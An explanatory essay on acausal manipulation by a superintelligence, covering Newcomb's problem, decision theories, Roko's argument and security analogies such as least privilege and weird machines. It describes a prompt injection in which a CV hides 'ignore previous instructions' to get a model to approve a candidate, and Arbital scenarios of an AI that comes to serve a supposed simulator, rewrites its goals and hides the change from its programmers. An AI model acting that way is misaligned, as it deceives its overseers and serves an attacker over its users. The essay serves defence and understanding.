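# Protecting human reasoning from acausal manipulation by a superintelligence

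## Acausal influence and the decision theory behind it

Acausal influence is an effect on an agent's choice that arises because the agent models or resembles another agent, with no signal passing between them. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of which choices are rational, and grew out of a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Writers on artificial intelligence later applied it to superintelligence, meaning an agent that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including predicting and persuading people. Their hardest cases involve a distant superintelligence, one that cannot signal to a person because it lies in the future, out of physical reach or in another possible world. A person might still imagine it, work out what it would do, and act on the answer.

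A few people have found this idea frightening. Most writers on the subject think such threats do not work on present-day humans, but both their reasons and the replies draw on some decision theory.

### How choices can depend on each other without a signal

Two friends with dead phones lose each other in a foreign city. Each walks back to the station clock where they met that morning, because each expects the other to think of it. They don't communicate after they separate, yet each friend's choice depends on how the other thinks. If one were the kind of person who goes straight to the hotel, and the other knew it, both would go to the hotel.

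The friends rely on prediction, but Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, say that similarity can create the same kind of dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, illustrate similarity with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Anyone who sees one add 6288 and 1048 and show 7336 can be nearly sure what the other shows for the same sum, although neither machine affects the other.

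Their human case is a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. Two people who reason in the same way sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. But because the twins reason in the same way, they will probably make the same choice and get either $1,000,000 each or $1,000 each.

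"Influence" is a loose word for this, because neither twin's choice causes the other's. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of dependence should matter at all when a person decides what to do.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle that Nozick made famous. A person faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take the opaque box alone or take both. Beforehand, a predictor studied the person and guessed the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected the person to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The contents cannot change now.

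| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let p be the predictor's accuracy, the same for people who take one box and people who take two. The expected value of each choice, given that the person makes it, is then:

One box: p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 0 = 1,000,000p

Two boxes: p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

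Taking one box has the higher expected payoff when 1,000,000p > 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p, which simplifies to p > 0.5005, so a predictor slightly more accurate than a coin flip is enough. At 75% accuracy, the case Cooper and colleagues work through, the expected payoff is $750,000 for one box and $251,000 for two.

The threshold is so low because the large prize is a thousand times the small one. Neal (2026) points out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that if the ratio were ten to one, the predictor would need to beat 55%. He adds that the accuracy has to hold for the particular person choosing, given everything she knows about herself. A predictor's general success rate may not apply to her. His example is an imaginary game show from an earlier paper, in which the host's oracle is right 99% of the time. One contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and the oracle asked her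 only whether she was one. She knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty, and the 99% record no longer gives her a reason to take one box.

A second way to calculate the expected values uses q, the probability that the million is already in the opaque box. Since the contents are fixed, q doesn't depend on the person's choice. Taking one box then has an expected value of $1,000,000q, and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000q + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, and the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison.

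### What the decision theories recommend

Causal decision theory endorses the second sum. It tells an agent to weigh what an act would cause and ignore what the act merely indicates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as preferring efficacy to auspiciousness. The theory therefore recommends taking both boxes and defecting against the twin. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) shows the reasoning for two identical programs playing for small stakes. If the other program cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth 2q + 1. Critics object that people who take one box end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that the set-up rewards irrationality. They can also grant that someone who expects to meet the predictor would benefit from becoming a one-boxer in advance, and still hold that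 leaving the $1,000 behind is a mistake.

Evidential decision theory uses the first sum. It ranks acts by how good the news of having performed them would be, using probabilities conditional on the act, so it recommends taking one box whenever p exceeds 0.5005. It also recommends cooperating with the twin. Critics point to an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. On a simple reading, the theory recommends not smoking there, although abstaining protects nobody. The philosopher Ellery Eells replied that a would-be smoker already notices her own craving, and once she has taken it into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Eells used the same reasoning to argue that the theory recommends taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem, so accepting his reply means giving up the theory's distinctive one-box verdict.

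The logical decision theories include timeless, functional and updateless decision theory. According to the article *Newcomb's Problem*, they share the principle that an agent should decide as though choosing the output of its own decision algorithm. In timeless decision theory, the agent's model of the world includes that output as a single fact that affects both the prediction and the act. Functional decision theory, in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, selects the output with the best results, taking into account everything that computes or accurately represents the agent's decision procedure. It recommends taking one box because the predictor contains a working model of the agent, and it permits smoking because the lesion contains no such model. The theory requires an agent to consider what would happen if a mathematical function gave an output that it does not in fact give, which is like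 supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from such a supposition.

An agent following updateless decision theory chooses a whole policy, a rule for what to do in every situation it might meet. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to formulate functional decision theory in terms of policies too. Their example of a traveller dying in the desert shows why choosing policies can matter. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. Once she is there, paying gains her nothing, so she would keep the money if she followed causal or evidential decision theory. The driver would foresee this and leave her behind. If her policy were to pay, she would get the ride. Precommitment, or binding oneself to a policy before the situation arises, would also save her.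 People who recommend refusing blackmail on principle reason similarly.

### An open dispute

Causal decision theory has wide academic support. Soares and Fallenstein, who think it inadequate, still call it the modern academic standard. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey of professional philosophers that included Newcomb's problem. Of the 1,071 who answered that question, 39% favored taking two boxes and 31% favored one, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. Nearly all the rest were undecided or gave another answer. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an essay on the same data, gives 73% for two boxes and 21% for one among decision theorists, though there were only 48 of them. The essay's author thinks the majority is badly wrong.

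Votes do not settle the matter, and Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argues that intuitions about familiar choices cannot settle it either. Neal disagrees. He thinks philosophers have failed to agree for fifty-seven years because they left the predictor mysterious. He describes predictors that someone with enough money could build today, which would sort people into categories and predict from each category's statistics, and he argues that anyone facing one should clearly take both boxes. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) also makes the answer depend on how the predictor works. It lets the agent's decision theory affect the prediction, for instance through eye movements or brain activity that the predictor can measure, and finds that the comparison between theories depends heavily on the size of this effect.

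Near-perfect prediction can give even a causal decision theorist a reason to take one box. Neal argues that a predictor could achieve it only by simulating the person's thoughts, so the person choosing cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the million to go into it. Cooper and colleagues calculate that, at even odds of being the simulation, taking one box is worth $499,500 more than taking two (0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000). Rejecting the evidential and logical theories therefore does not by itself rule out every argument about a distant predictor. An attacker could try to exploit the same uncertainty through simulation capture, which is steering an agent by making it believe it is probably inside a simulation that the attacker controls.

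### Trade, threats and hijacking

In acausal trade, as Fox describes it in *Gems from the Wiki Acausal Trade*, two agents each work out what the other wants and provide it, to the benefit of both, even if they cannot communicate. Suppose one civilisation cares about music and another, which it can never reach, cares about forests. The first could plant some trees and the second could compose some music, provided each has good reason to think the other is doing the same. This condition is hard to meet. According to *Acausal Trade*, the arrangement works only between agents that can predict each other's behaviour, which they might do by knowing each other's source code or by having similarly built minds.

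An acausal threat is a threat that is never sent. The target, a person or system, infers it by reasoning about what another agent would do. Unlike a trade, which leaves both sides better off by their own standards, a threat pushes the target to do something it would never have done if it hadn't thought about the other agent. The best-known attempt to construct such a threat against living people is Roko's argument, in which a future superintelligence punishes those who foresaw it and did not help to build it.

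Ordinary manipulation differs from acausal manipulation because the manipulator sends a message. The sender of a fraudulent email chooses the words and can change them if the first version fails, and the recipient can delete the email, report it or show it to a friend. An acausal threat has no such sender, and the target supplies the wording. In practice, a person usually meets the idea in something another human wrote, which is an ordinary message from that writer, not the superintelligence. A superintelligence that manipulates someone through a screen is also using ordinary messages, however clever it is.

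Either route might lead to hijacking, which means turning a person's beliefs, values, attention or choices to an attacker's ends by a process the person would reject if they understood it. For example, a caller claims to be from a bank's fraud department and persuades a customer to move her savings into a "safe" account that he controls. She acts freely and to protect her money, but she would have hung up if she had understood how the call worked. A real bank clerk who persuades her to choose a stronger password also changes what she does, but this isn't hijacking, because she would have no complaint if she learned everything about how the clerk persuaded her. Acausal influence need not be hijacking either, since the friends at the station clock would endorse the reasoning that brought them there.

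### Why the question concerns humans

People already reason about one another without contact, and they do it tolerably well because human minds are much alike. *Acausal Trade* uses this as its everyday example, noting that a person knows others exist with similar goals, limits and habits of thought, even without knowing anyone in particular. A superintelligence is harder to reason about. A person can imagine one only in the way a weak chess player can imagine a grandmaster finding a winning move, without being able to say what the move is.

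In Newcomb's problem, only the predictor has to make predictions, and the person can trust it because of its record. Someone reasoning about a distant superintelligence has no such record to rely on and must herself predict an agent far more capable than she is. The superintelligence might predict her choices well while she knows almost nothing about its choices. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, which concerns AI systems, says that this kind of scenario poses no danger to the extent that the agent cannot model a dangerous mind or cannot consider logical decision theories. A human can easily learn to consider logical decision theories by reading about them, but can model a dangerous mind only in outline.

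An inaccurate picture of a superintelligence can still affect a person's choices, though. She can lose sleep over it or give money away because of it, whichever decision theory is correct, and even if no superintelligence at any place or time has the policy she imagined.

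## What has to be protected, and what computer security teaches about it

Security engineers begin by writing a threat model, which sets out what they want to protect, what an attacker can do and how an attack could arrive. Fear of a distant superintelligence is often too vague to act on, as in "it might get into my head", and a threat model makes it more specific. For example, a person who worries that she might give away her savings because of a threat she inferred has named a loss that she can take steps to prevent.

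### Attention, beliefs, values and choices

Suppose a nurse reads about Roko's argument. If she lies awake going over it, the argument has taken some of her attention. If she decides that a future machine will probably punish her, it has changed her beliefs, and if she then sends her savings to an AI laboratory, it has also changed her choices. Her values would change if she came to want the machine built for its own sake and cared less about her patients.

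She would notice the lost sleep at once. She could check the belief against evidence, although there is little evidence about distant superintelligences. She could also ask whether sending the money served anything she wanted. A change in her values would be harder to check, because she could judge it only by her current values, which might be the ones an attacker gave her.

*Cognitive Warfare* (Rushing, Hersch and Xu, 2026) sorts attacks on human minds by how fast they work. Acute effects, such as hesitation or a misread situation, appear within minutes to days. Chronic effects build up over weeks to years and change whom people trust and what they find believable. The nurse's sleepless night would be acute, and a slow change in what she cares about would be chronic. The paper advises military planners to judge an attack by whether people make worse decisions afterwards, because the number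 of people who saw a message doesn't show whether it had any effect. By that standard, merely reading Roko's argument does not harm the nurse.

### What the attacker can do

Rushing and colleagues also list what such an attacker needs: a way to reach the target, content that exploits her weaknesses, a way to spread it, and the ability to adapt when she resists. A distant superintelligence can't signal to the nurse, so it lacks all four. It may still be able to predict her, and it could have chosen its policy with her likely reaction in mind.

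People disagree about how well a superintelligence could predict humans. The critic Maciej Cegłowski suggests that it might be as poor at predicting and controlling us as Stephen Hawking was at predicting and controlling a cat, despite being much cleverer. MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI, discusses this comparison in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). It expects machine minds to have large advantages over biological ones, partly because engineers can redesign and enlarge them more easily.

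The cat also can't wonder what Hawking would do to it if it disobeyed, which protects it whatever his limits are. Even a perfect predictor couldn't influence the nurse with an acausal threat unless she thought about the threat. Her threat model therefore has to cover her own habits of thought as well as the attacker's abilities.

### Four dangers for an AI, and whether a person shares them

Arbital's page on modelling distant superintelligences lists four things that could go wrong when an AI thinks about such minds. In one, the AI models a hostile superintelligence in so much detail that it is in effect running one, and the simulated mind finds a way to take control. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes this as an adversary breaking out of an internal sandbox, which is a sealed area where a program can run without affecting anything else.

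The alignment researcher Paul Christiano explained in a comment on the page why he found this worry unconvincing. He thought it would matter only if AI development were so slow that having an AI speculate about aliens had become by far the best way to build a powerful system, and he considered development that slow a dead end for other reasons. He also expected any AI with that much internal computing power to be reasoning already about how it ought to think. The important question would then be whether the AI judged its own robustness accurately, a problem its designers have to solve anyway. Finally, he argued that people who raise concerns that sound crazy need better evidence than usual, because researchers will dismiss such concerns, and nobody will listen to the real ones if too many turn out to be baseless.

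Eliezer Yudkowsky, the page's main author, replied that he had in mind an AI whose builders limit its preferences so that it uses only a fraction of its power. If that AI models a hostile superintelligence, the modelled mind is smaller than the AI but has no such restraint. He partly agreed about credibility, and said he would not start with this danger when talking to people who already had trouble taking the subject seriously.

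Yudkowsky's reply depends on the AI holding back a large reserve of computing power that the hostile mind could use, and a human has no comparable reserve. The nurse imagines the superintelligence with the same brain she uses for everything else, so any scheme she attributes to it is one she thought of or read about. Christiano's point about robustness applies better to her. She can learn which subjects she thinks about badly, or that she thinks about them badly at two in the morning, and this is useful whether or not any superintelligence exists.

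An AI might also come to believe that a superintelligence is simulating it and controls its surroundings. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* calls this a "remote root attack". On many computers, the root account has permission to do anything, and in a remote root attack an intruder gains that permission through a network. The page applies the phrase to an AI whose goals refer to the causes of what it senses. For example, the AI might try to do what its programmers really want and treat the keystrokes it receives as evidence of their wishes. If it became convinced that a simulator was producing the keystrokes, it might serve the simulator instead.

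According to Arbital, the AI's own model of the superintelligence does the immediate harm in this attack, because the AI predicts what the superintelligence would do and changes its behaviour to suit. Arbital adds that the superintelligence would even prefer the AI to believe in many simulations without having to run them. Nothing crosses a network, so a firewall, which blocks hostile traffic at the network's edge, would have nothing to block. The attack doesn't even require the attacker to exist. But the whole mechanism is inside the target, so someone who is frightening herself with a prediction can question it or stop acting on it, whereas the victim of an ordinary intrusion can't switch off the intruder's computer.

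This danger partly carries over to people, since a person can also come to believe that she is in a simulation, but "root" is a poor description of her situation. An AI that defers to whoever is behind its keyboard has a single point of failure, but no single belief gives access to everything the nurse wants. If she became convinced that she lived in a simulation, she would presumably still love her sister and dislike being cold.

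Blackmail carries over most directly from AIs to people. In Arbital's example, an AI imagines a paperclip maximiser, a stock character in writing on AI risk whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI concludes that the maximiser will do something terrible unless it immediately rewrites its own goals to favour paperclips and hides the change from its programmers. A person can reason in much the same way without simulating anything. The nurse could not comply by deciding to care about paperclips, but she could hand over money or time, or keep the matter from friends who might talk her out of it.

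The remaining danger is to others, because an AI that models an alien civilisation in enough detail might create conscious beings inside itself and cause them to suffer. Yudkowsky credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name for this, "mindcrime". A human imagines an alien in far less detail, so she creates no comparable victim. She may instead fear that a superintelligence will create copies of her and hurt them, but those copies would be hostages in a blackmail threat.

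### Where an attack could enter

A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker can feed something into it, such as a login form or an open network connection. Engineers shrink it by removing the points they don't need. The nurse's attack surface includes her phone, books and conversations, any of which can expose her to a human's account of a threat. She could stop reading about the subject, much as Arbital recommends building the first advanced AIs so that they don't think about aliens, but she would still be able to imagine a threat herself.

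Programmers treat any data from outside a program as untrusted, so the program must check it before acting on it. People do the same with a stranger's email, but they tend to trust conclusions they have reached themselves. People arrive at an acausal threat through their own reasoning, so it doesn't look like a demand from someone hostile. The nurse would do better to treat it like an anonymous letter making the same demand.

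Some systems also keep data from being treated as commands. Callers could once control telephone switches by whistling into the handset, because control signals and voices shared a line. In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) recounts that the trick stopped working after AT&T moved the control signals to a separate channel in the 1980s. He traces many computer vulnerabilities to the same mixing of data with commands. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types a database command into a web form field meant for data such as a name, and the database runs it.

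Language models have no separate channel for commands. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) describes a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore previous instructions and approve him for interview. The model may comply because it handles both the recruiter's request and the CV as text from which to predict the next word. Programmers can fix SQL injection completely by making the database treat everything a user types as data. David C thinks language models may never have an equally complete fix.

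Humans do somewhat better. The nurse can read a villain's orders in a novel without obeying them, but an argument she reads may change how she reasons about what she reads next. To rule that out, she would have to stop learning from other people.

### Limiting the damage

When engineers can't keep bad input out, they can limit what it does. Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system gets only the permissions it needs. David C recommends a version for language models, which came out of an online discussion, in which a model handling input from a stranger has only the permissions one would give that stranger. A model that reads email from the public should therefore have no access to privileged tools.

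The nurse could adopt the same rule for speculative reasoning. She might let thoughts about distant superintelligences lead her to another article or a conversation, but never to a bank transfer or a secret. To enforce the rule, she could require her sister's approval for any transfer above $500. The drawback is that she might not act on a strange argument for giving money even if it were correct. She would know the rule was failing if she found herself looking for a reason to make an exception.

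Isolation is stricter, since a program in a sandbox can't affect anything outside it. The nearest human equivalent is supposing something for the sake of argument. A crime novelist can plan a murder all morning without acting on the plan. The separation is imperfect, because an imagined threat can frighten the person who imagined it, and she can't shut down her fear the way an engineer shuts down a sandbox. If the nurse still acts on the scenario or dreads it after she has stopped supposing it, the isolation has failed.

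### Noticing an attack and recovering from it

Logs help engineers notice an attack. David C advises them to record enough to identify suspicious activity, perhaps including all of a model's inputs and outputs. He points out that an attacker will probably have to refine his method, so failed attempts can give an early warning. A distant superintelligence makes no attempts that anyone could record, but a diary could still help the nurse notice slow changes in her views. If she wrote down in January what she cared about and why, she could compare it with her views in June without relying on a memory that might have shifted along with them. A difference wouldn't prove that anything had gone wrong, but it would give her something to look into.

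Engineers patch a flaw once they understand it. Learning why an argument fails is a kind of patch too, though it may cover only that argument. David C criticizes filters that block phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" for a similar reason, since an attacker can reword the request endlessly. If the nurse knows only what is wrong with Roko's argument, a new version with aliens in place of a future machine may frighten her just as much. A reason to ignore any threat she can't verify would cover both versions.

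When a patch comes too late, engineers can restore a system from a backup made before the attack, but nobody has a backup of a mind. The nurse could reread her diary and talk to friends who knew her before, but some losses would remain. A commenter on Arbital's page about coerced beliefs argues that people can limit the total damage from an AI's mistaken beliefs by correcting each one, if there are only a few and a few can't be disastrous. Similarly, the nurse can recover from a bad week more easily than from losing her savings, so it makes sense for her to protect the savings first.

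A reply on the same page points out that if a distant superintelligence really did run a million simulations of the AI, the AI would be right to believe it was probably in one, so a procedure that removes only false beliefs would leave that belief alone. The nurse has a related problem. If she went back to an earlier state, she would lose what she had learned since, along with any damage. To undo only the damage, she would need to know which of her changes of mind should have happened, whereas an engineer restoring a computer already knows which files should be there.

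### Why an exploit needs a specification

Security researchers have had to answer a version of this question for software. Communications of the ACM's *Technical Perspective* describes exploits as techniques that repeatedly and reliably make systems behave against their builders' intent. The security researcher Thomas Dullien wanted a more exact definition, and in the abstract of a talk he blamed the lack of a clear one for muddled thinking about how to stop attacks (Dullien, 2018).

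*Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (Dullien, 2017) describes the machine a programmer has in mind as a set of states and rules for moving between them. The program makes a real computer imitate that machine. Normally, each state of the computer matches a state of the intended machine or a harmless step between two of them. A programming mistake or a hardware fault can put the computer into a state that matches neither, which Dullien calls a weird state. The program keeps running and applies its usual rules to a state they were never meant for, and an attacker who understands the result can steer it by choosing the next inputs. The program has then become a weird machine, a term that Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces to a 2009 talk. Dullien defines an exploit as a set of inputs that makes the weird machine violate a security property of the intended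 machine.

His example is a small program that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each with a password. Anyone who enters a password gets the matching secret, and the program then deletes both. The security property is that an attacker who doesn't know a password can do no better than guess. Passwords are 32-bit numbers, so the attacker's chance of obtaining a particular secret in n tries must be at most n/2³². For a thousand tries, this is about one in 4.3 million.

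Dullien then lets the attacker change a single bit almost anywhere in the computer's memory. In one version of the program, each entry fills three memory cells, which hold a password, a secret and the address of the next entry. The attacker places his own entry just before the victim's and uses his one change to raise the stored address of his entry by one. The program now starts reading his entry one cell too late, so it treats his secret as the password and the first cell of the victim's entry as the address. When he enters his secret as a password, the program deletes the misread entry and writes a new address into its last cell, overwriting the victim's password. The attacker knows this address, so he enters it as the password and gets the victim's secret. A second version keeps passwords and secrets in a plain list without addresses, and Dullien proves that changing one bit gives the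 attacker no significant advantage there.

During the successful attack, the program runs only its own instructions, in an order its author allowed. Something similar could happen to a person who reasons carefully from a bad starting point. The nurse takes small risks of serious harm seriously, which is why she checks every dose twice. If she applies this rule to an imaginary punisher, then however unlikely she thinks the punisher is, she can imagine a punishment terrible enough to outweigh the low probability, and by the same rule she should hand over her savings.

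The comparison suggests some defences. Dullien finds that complexity helps the attacker, so the nurse has a reason to prefer a short rule about threats to a long calculation about who might be simulating whom. He also favours defences that detect many kinds of weird state and stop the program quickly over defences that block one method of attack. The nurse could likewise stop and talk to someone whenever a line of thought ends in a demand for secrecy, whatever argument led her there.

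Experts often misjudge whether a flaw is exploitable. Dullien recalls several flaws that much of the security community considered harmless until attackers used them, including random hardware errors that flip bits in memory. Confident claims that acausal manipulation is impossible therefore deserve some caution. But in those cases, working attacks showed that the flaws were exploitable. Communications of the ACM calls an exploit a constructive proof of vulnerability, and a story about how a distant superintelligence might control someone does not provide such a proof.

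### Hijacked or persuaded

Dullien can call a state weird because he knows what the programmer intended. He points out that nobody can define a flaw without some idea of the correct program. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019) also defines exploits by comparison. It counts an attack on a running program as an exploit if the attack produces behaviour that no code written in the program's original language could have produced.

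No one has written a specification for the nurse. Suppose a colleague shows her how farms treat animals, and after a month's thought she gives up meat. Suppose she also spends a weekend with a religious group that keeps her awake and away from her friends, and she comes home a believer. Most people would say the colleague persuaded her and the group hijacked her. Yet she might have objected to both results beforehand, and she is glad of both afterward.

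The definition of hijacking avoids part of this difficulty, because it depends on whether she would reject the process if she understood it, whatever she thinks of the result. Her colleague's influence easily passes that test, but the group's is harder to judge. If someone explains to her afterwards that lack of sleep made her suggestible, she may answer that she had to be exhausted before she could hear the truth, and that answer may itself be an effect of the weekend. Her earlier self would be a more independent judge, but could use her old opinions to reject anything new she learned about good and bad ways of changing one's mind.

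Her behaviour doesn't settle the matter either. A fraudster's call and a genuine warning from a bank can both lead a customer to move her money, so checking only whether an honest conversation could have had the same outcome would miss the fraud. Rushing and colleagues propose testing whether people decide worse. This works when everyone agrees on what a good decision would be, as they might for a commander identifying an aircraft. But people who disagree about the treatment of animals will also disagree about whether the nurse decided well when she gave up meat.

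The nurse can still protect something without a complete account of her values. Dullien proved that one version of his program was safe without listing everything it should do. He only had to show that nobody without the password could do better than guess. The nurse could likewise choose a few properties to protect. She might resolve to make no irreversible decision within a month of first hearing the argument for it, and to stay free to discuss her reasons with people who disagree. The religious group broke the second rule, and her colleague broke neither. But a clever enough persuader could follow both rules and still lead her to values she would now find appalling.

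The table lists candidate defences for Arbital's four dangers and for the ordinary messages that can also carry an attack.

| Route | Asset at risk | Candidate defence |
|---|---|---|
| An imagined hostile mind gains influence | A human's attention; control of the whole system in an AI | Learning which subjects one thinks about badly, and leaving them when tired or afraid |
| Coerced beliefs about one's environment | Beliefs, and the choices that depend on them | Goals that don't all depend on one belief |
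| Blackmail through an inferred threat | Choices and attention | A general policy of refusing threats; another person's approval for large or irreversible acts |
| Harm to simulated minds | The welfare of those minds | Limits on how detailed an AI's models can be; a human needs no defence |
| Human writing that passes on a threat | Attention and beliefs | Treating the threat as untrusted input, even after working it out for oneself |
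| Persuasion by a superintelligence that can send messages | Values | A dated record of one's values; time and outside discussion before any irreversible decision |

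## Whether an acausal threat can work on a human

### Roko's argument

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence that Yudkowsky had founded. Members were then discussing Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and his idea of coherent extrapolated volition, a hypothetical procedure that would let an AI pursue human goals while leaving room for moral progress. Roko argued that an AI built on both ideas might torture some of the people who had tried to create it.

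His argument needs six premises:

1. A superintelligence that pursues humanity's extrapolated goals will one day exist.
2. The sooner it exists, the more people it can save. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a hostile account of the affair, puts the cost of delay at more than 150,000 deaths a day.
3. The superintelligence will hurt a few people if doing so helps many more.
4. It follows something like timeless decision theory, so it can choose a policy on punishment for the effect that people's predictions of the policy had before it existed.
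5. Some people living now can predict that policy, and they will give more money if they expect punishment for giving too little.
6. The superintelligence can punish them, either in person or by hurting simulated copies that they care about as they care about themselves.

If all six hold, the superintelligence has a reason to punish anyone who knew about risks to humanity's survival and gave less than their whole disposable income to reducing them. People who had never heard of the matter would be safe, because a threat they couldn't think of couldn't have changed what they did. Roko called this "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

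*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* explains that Roko concluded nobody should build such an AI. He wanted researchers to replace coherent extrapolated volition with a goal that couldn't lead an AI to punish its own supporters. He was not asking for money, and the familiar version, in which the argument is a reason to help build the machine, comes from later retellings. Yudkowsky deleted the post, which had frightened some readers, but he did not think the argument was right.

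He rejected the premise about hurting a few people to help many. Torture and blackmail go against common human values, so he thought an AI that pursued those values would not use either. RationalWiki disputes the premise about copies. Someone who doesn't regard a copy as herself has no reason to fear for it, so the AI gains nothing by hurting it. Neither objection covers every version of the threat. A superintelligence with no concern for humans might want to exist just as much as a kind one, and if it arrived during the nurse's lifetime, it wouldn't need a copy of her.

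### What any acausal threat needs

LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* reduces the argument to two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice is deciding whether to leave a large sum of money for Bob, who won't exist until long after she chooses. She has his complete source code, which shows that he will do things she likes if she leaves the money and things she dislikes if she doesn't. If she is certain that Bob will exist, she seems to have no choice but to pay. If the code instead showed that Bob followed causal decision theory, she could keep her money, because such an agent wouldn't use resources to punish a past choice.

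For Bob's acausal threat to work on Alice, she must predict him well enough for her choice to depend on what he would really do. Bob must predict how Alice would respond to each policy he might adopt. A policy of punishing her must also leave Bob better off than leaving her alone or only pretending that he would punish her.

The nurse has no such code to read. She is more like someone who has heard that a man named Bob may be born one day and tries to guess his temper.

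The superintelligence would find its half of the prediction easier. RationalWiki doubts that it could reconstruct a person who died long before, since the information needed would be gone. Surviving bank records might still show whether the nurse gave money, but they wouldn't show why. If she would have given the same amount whatever she expected, a policy of punishing people like her gained nothing. The superintelligence has to know what she would have done if she had predicted a different policy, and no record contains that.

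### Yudkowsky's obstacles

In a 2014 Reddit statement, which LessWrong reproduces, Yudkowsky explained why he thought the argument fails. He began with the obstacle most people think of, which is that the nurse has already given or kept her money by the time the superintelligence exists. Punishing her uses up resources and can't change the past, so a superintelligence that follows causal decision theory won't punish her.

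Yudkowsky, who had proposed a rival to causal decision theory, did not rely on the objection that punishment comes too late. He pointed out that most theories on which two players can rationally cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma also weaken that objection. If an agent can have reason to cooperate because its choice is linked to another's, it might have reason to punish for the same reason.

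Yudkowsky also argued that people know too little for such a threat to work on them. Under the theory he proposed, two players can cooperate only if each knows certain things about the other, even when both want to cooperate. A threat requires the same knowledge, which the victim has good reason to avoid acquiring. He wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become a victim even by trying. Raemon (2023), in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, makes a similar point about computing power. Vaguely imagining a future AI does not count as simulating it, and Raemon would want a brain at least the size of a planet, and a lot of time spent on moral philosophy, before attempting a simulation detailed enough to make a specific deal with such an AI.

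Even a victim who knew a good deal would face a further obstacle, on which Yudkowsky's statement mainly relies. A blackmailing AI would prefer that its victim believe in the punishment without the AI using any resources to punish anyone. He compared this to winning a trusting player's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and then defecting, which for the blackmailer means not carrying out the threat. The AI therefore has a reason to punish only if the victim could have told that it wasn't going to. Two AIs that knew each other very well and badly wanted to cooperate might become that confident about each other's behavior. Yudkowsky saw no reason for a human to try, since success would only give the blackmailer a motive to carry out its threats.

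He added that he was withholding other obstacles in case somebody found a way around the ones he had described. Readers have only his word that these exist and can't evaluate them. He concluded that, as far as he knew, the threat does not work and had never succeeded against anyone.

### When bluffing costs less

A small calculation makes the point about bluffing exact. It is an original illustration, not Yudkowsky's, and its numbers are invented.

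Suppose a superintelligence must choose between a real threat, under which it punishes the nurse if she doesn't comply, and a bluff, under which it never punishes her. If she believes the threat, she complies with probability q. If she detects a bluff, she never complies, and she detects a bluff with probability d. Her compliance is worth G to the superintelligence, and punishing her costs it c. The two policies then have these expected values:

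Real threat: q × G − (1 − q) × c

Bluff: (1 − d) × q × G

The real threat is worth more when:

d × q × G > (1 − q) × c

The left side is the compliance the superintelligence would lose by bluffing, and the right side is what it should expect to spend on punishment. With q = 0.2, G = 100 and c = 1, the condition becomes 20d > 0.8, so d must exceed 0.04.

| Chance that she detects a bluff (d) | Value of a real threat | Value of a bluff |
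|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.2 | 20 |
| 0.04 | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| 0.10 | 19.2 | 18 |

If a human cannot tell a bluff from a real intention, d = 0, and bluffing is the better policy for the superintelligence no matter how much her compliance is worth. This holds even though the calculation makes two assumptions that favour a real threat. The first is that the superintelligence can choose its policy as if the nurse's response still depended on it, which causal decision theory does not allow. The second is that the nurse never mistakes a real threat for a bluff.

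The threshold of 0.04 is not reassuring by itself, because it falls as G grows relative to c. If the nurse's compliance were worth 1,000,000 and c were still 1, d would have to exceed only 0.000004. A superintelligence might value its own existence at far more than 1,000,000, and it might give up very little by hurting one simulated person. A commenter on Raemon's post asked why punishment wouldn't make sense if it raised the chance of compliance even slightly. The commenter is right about the arithmetic, since in the original example punishment pays once it raises the nurse's chance of complying by more than 0.8 percentage points. When the stakes are high enough, the reassurance therefore requires that humans can't detect these bluffs at all, not just that they are bad at it.

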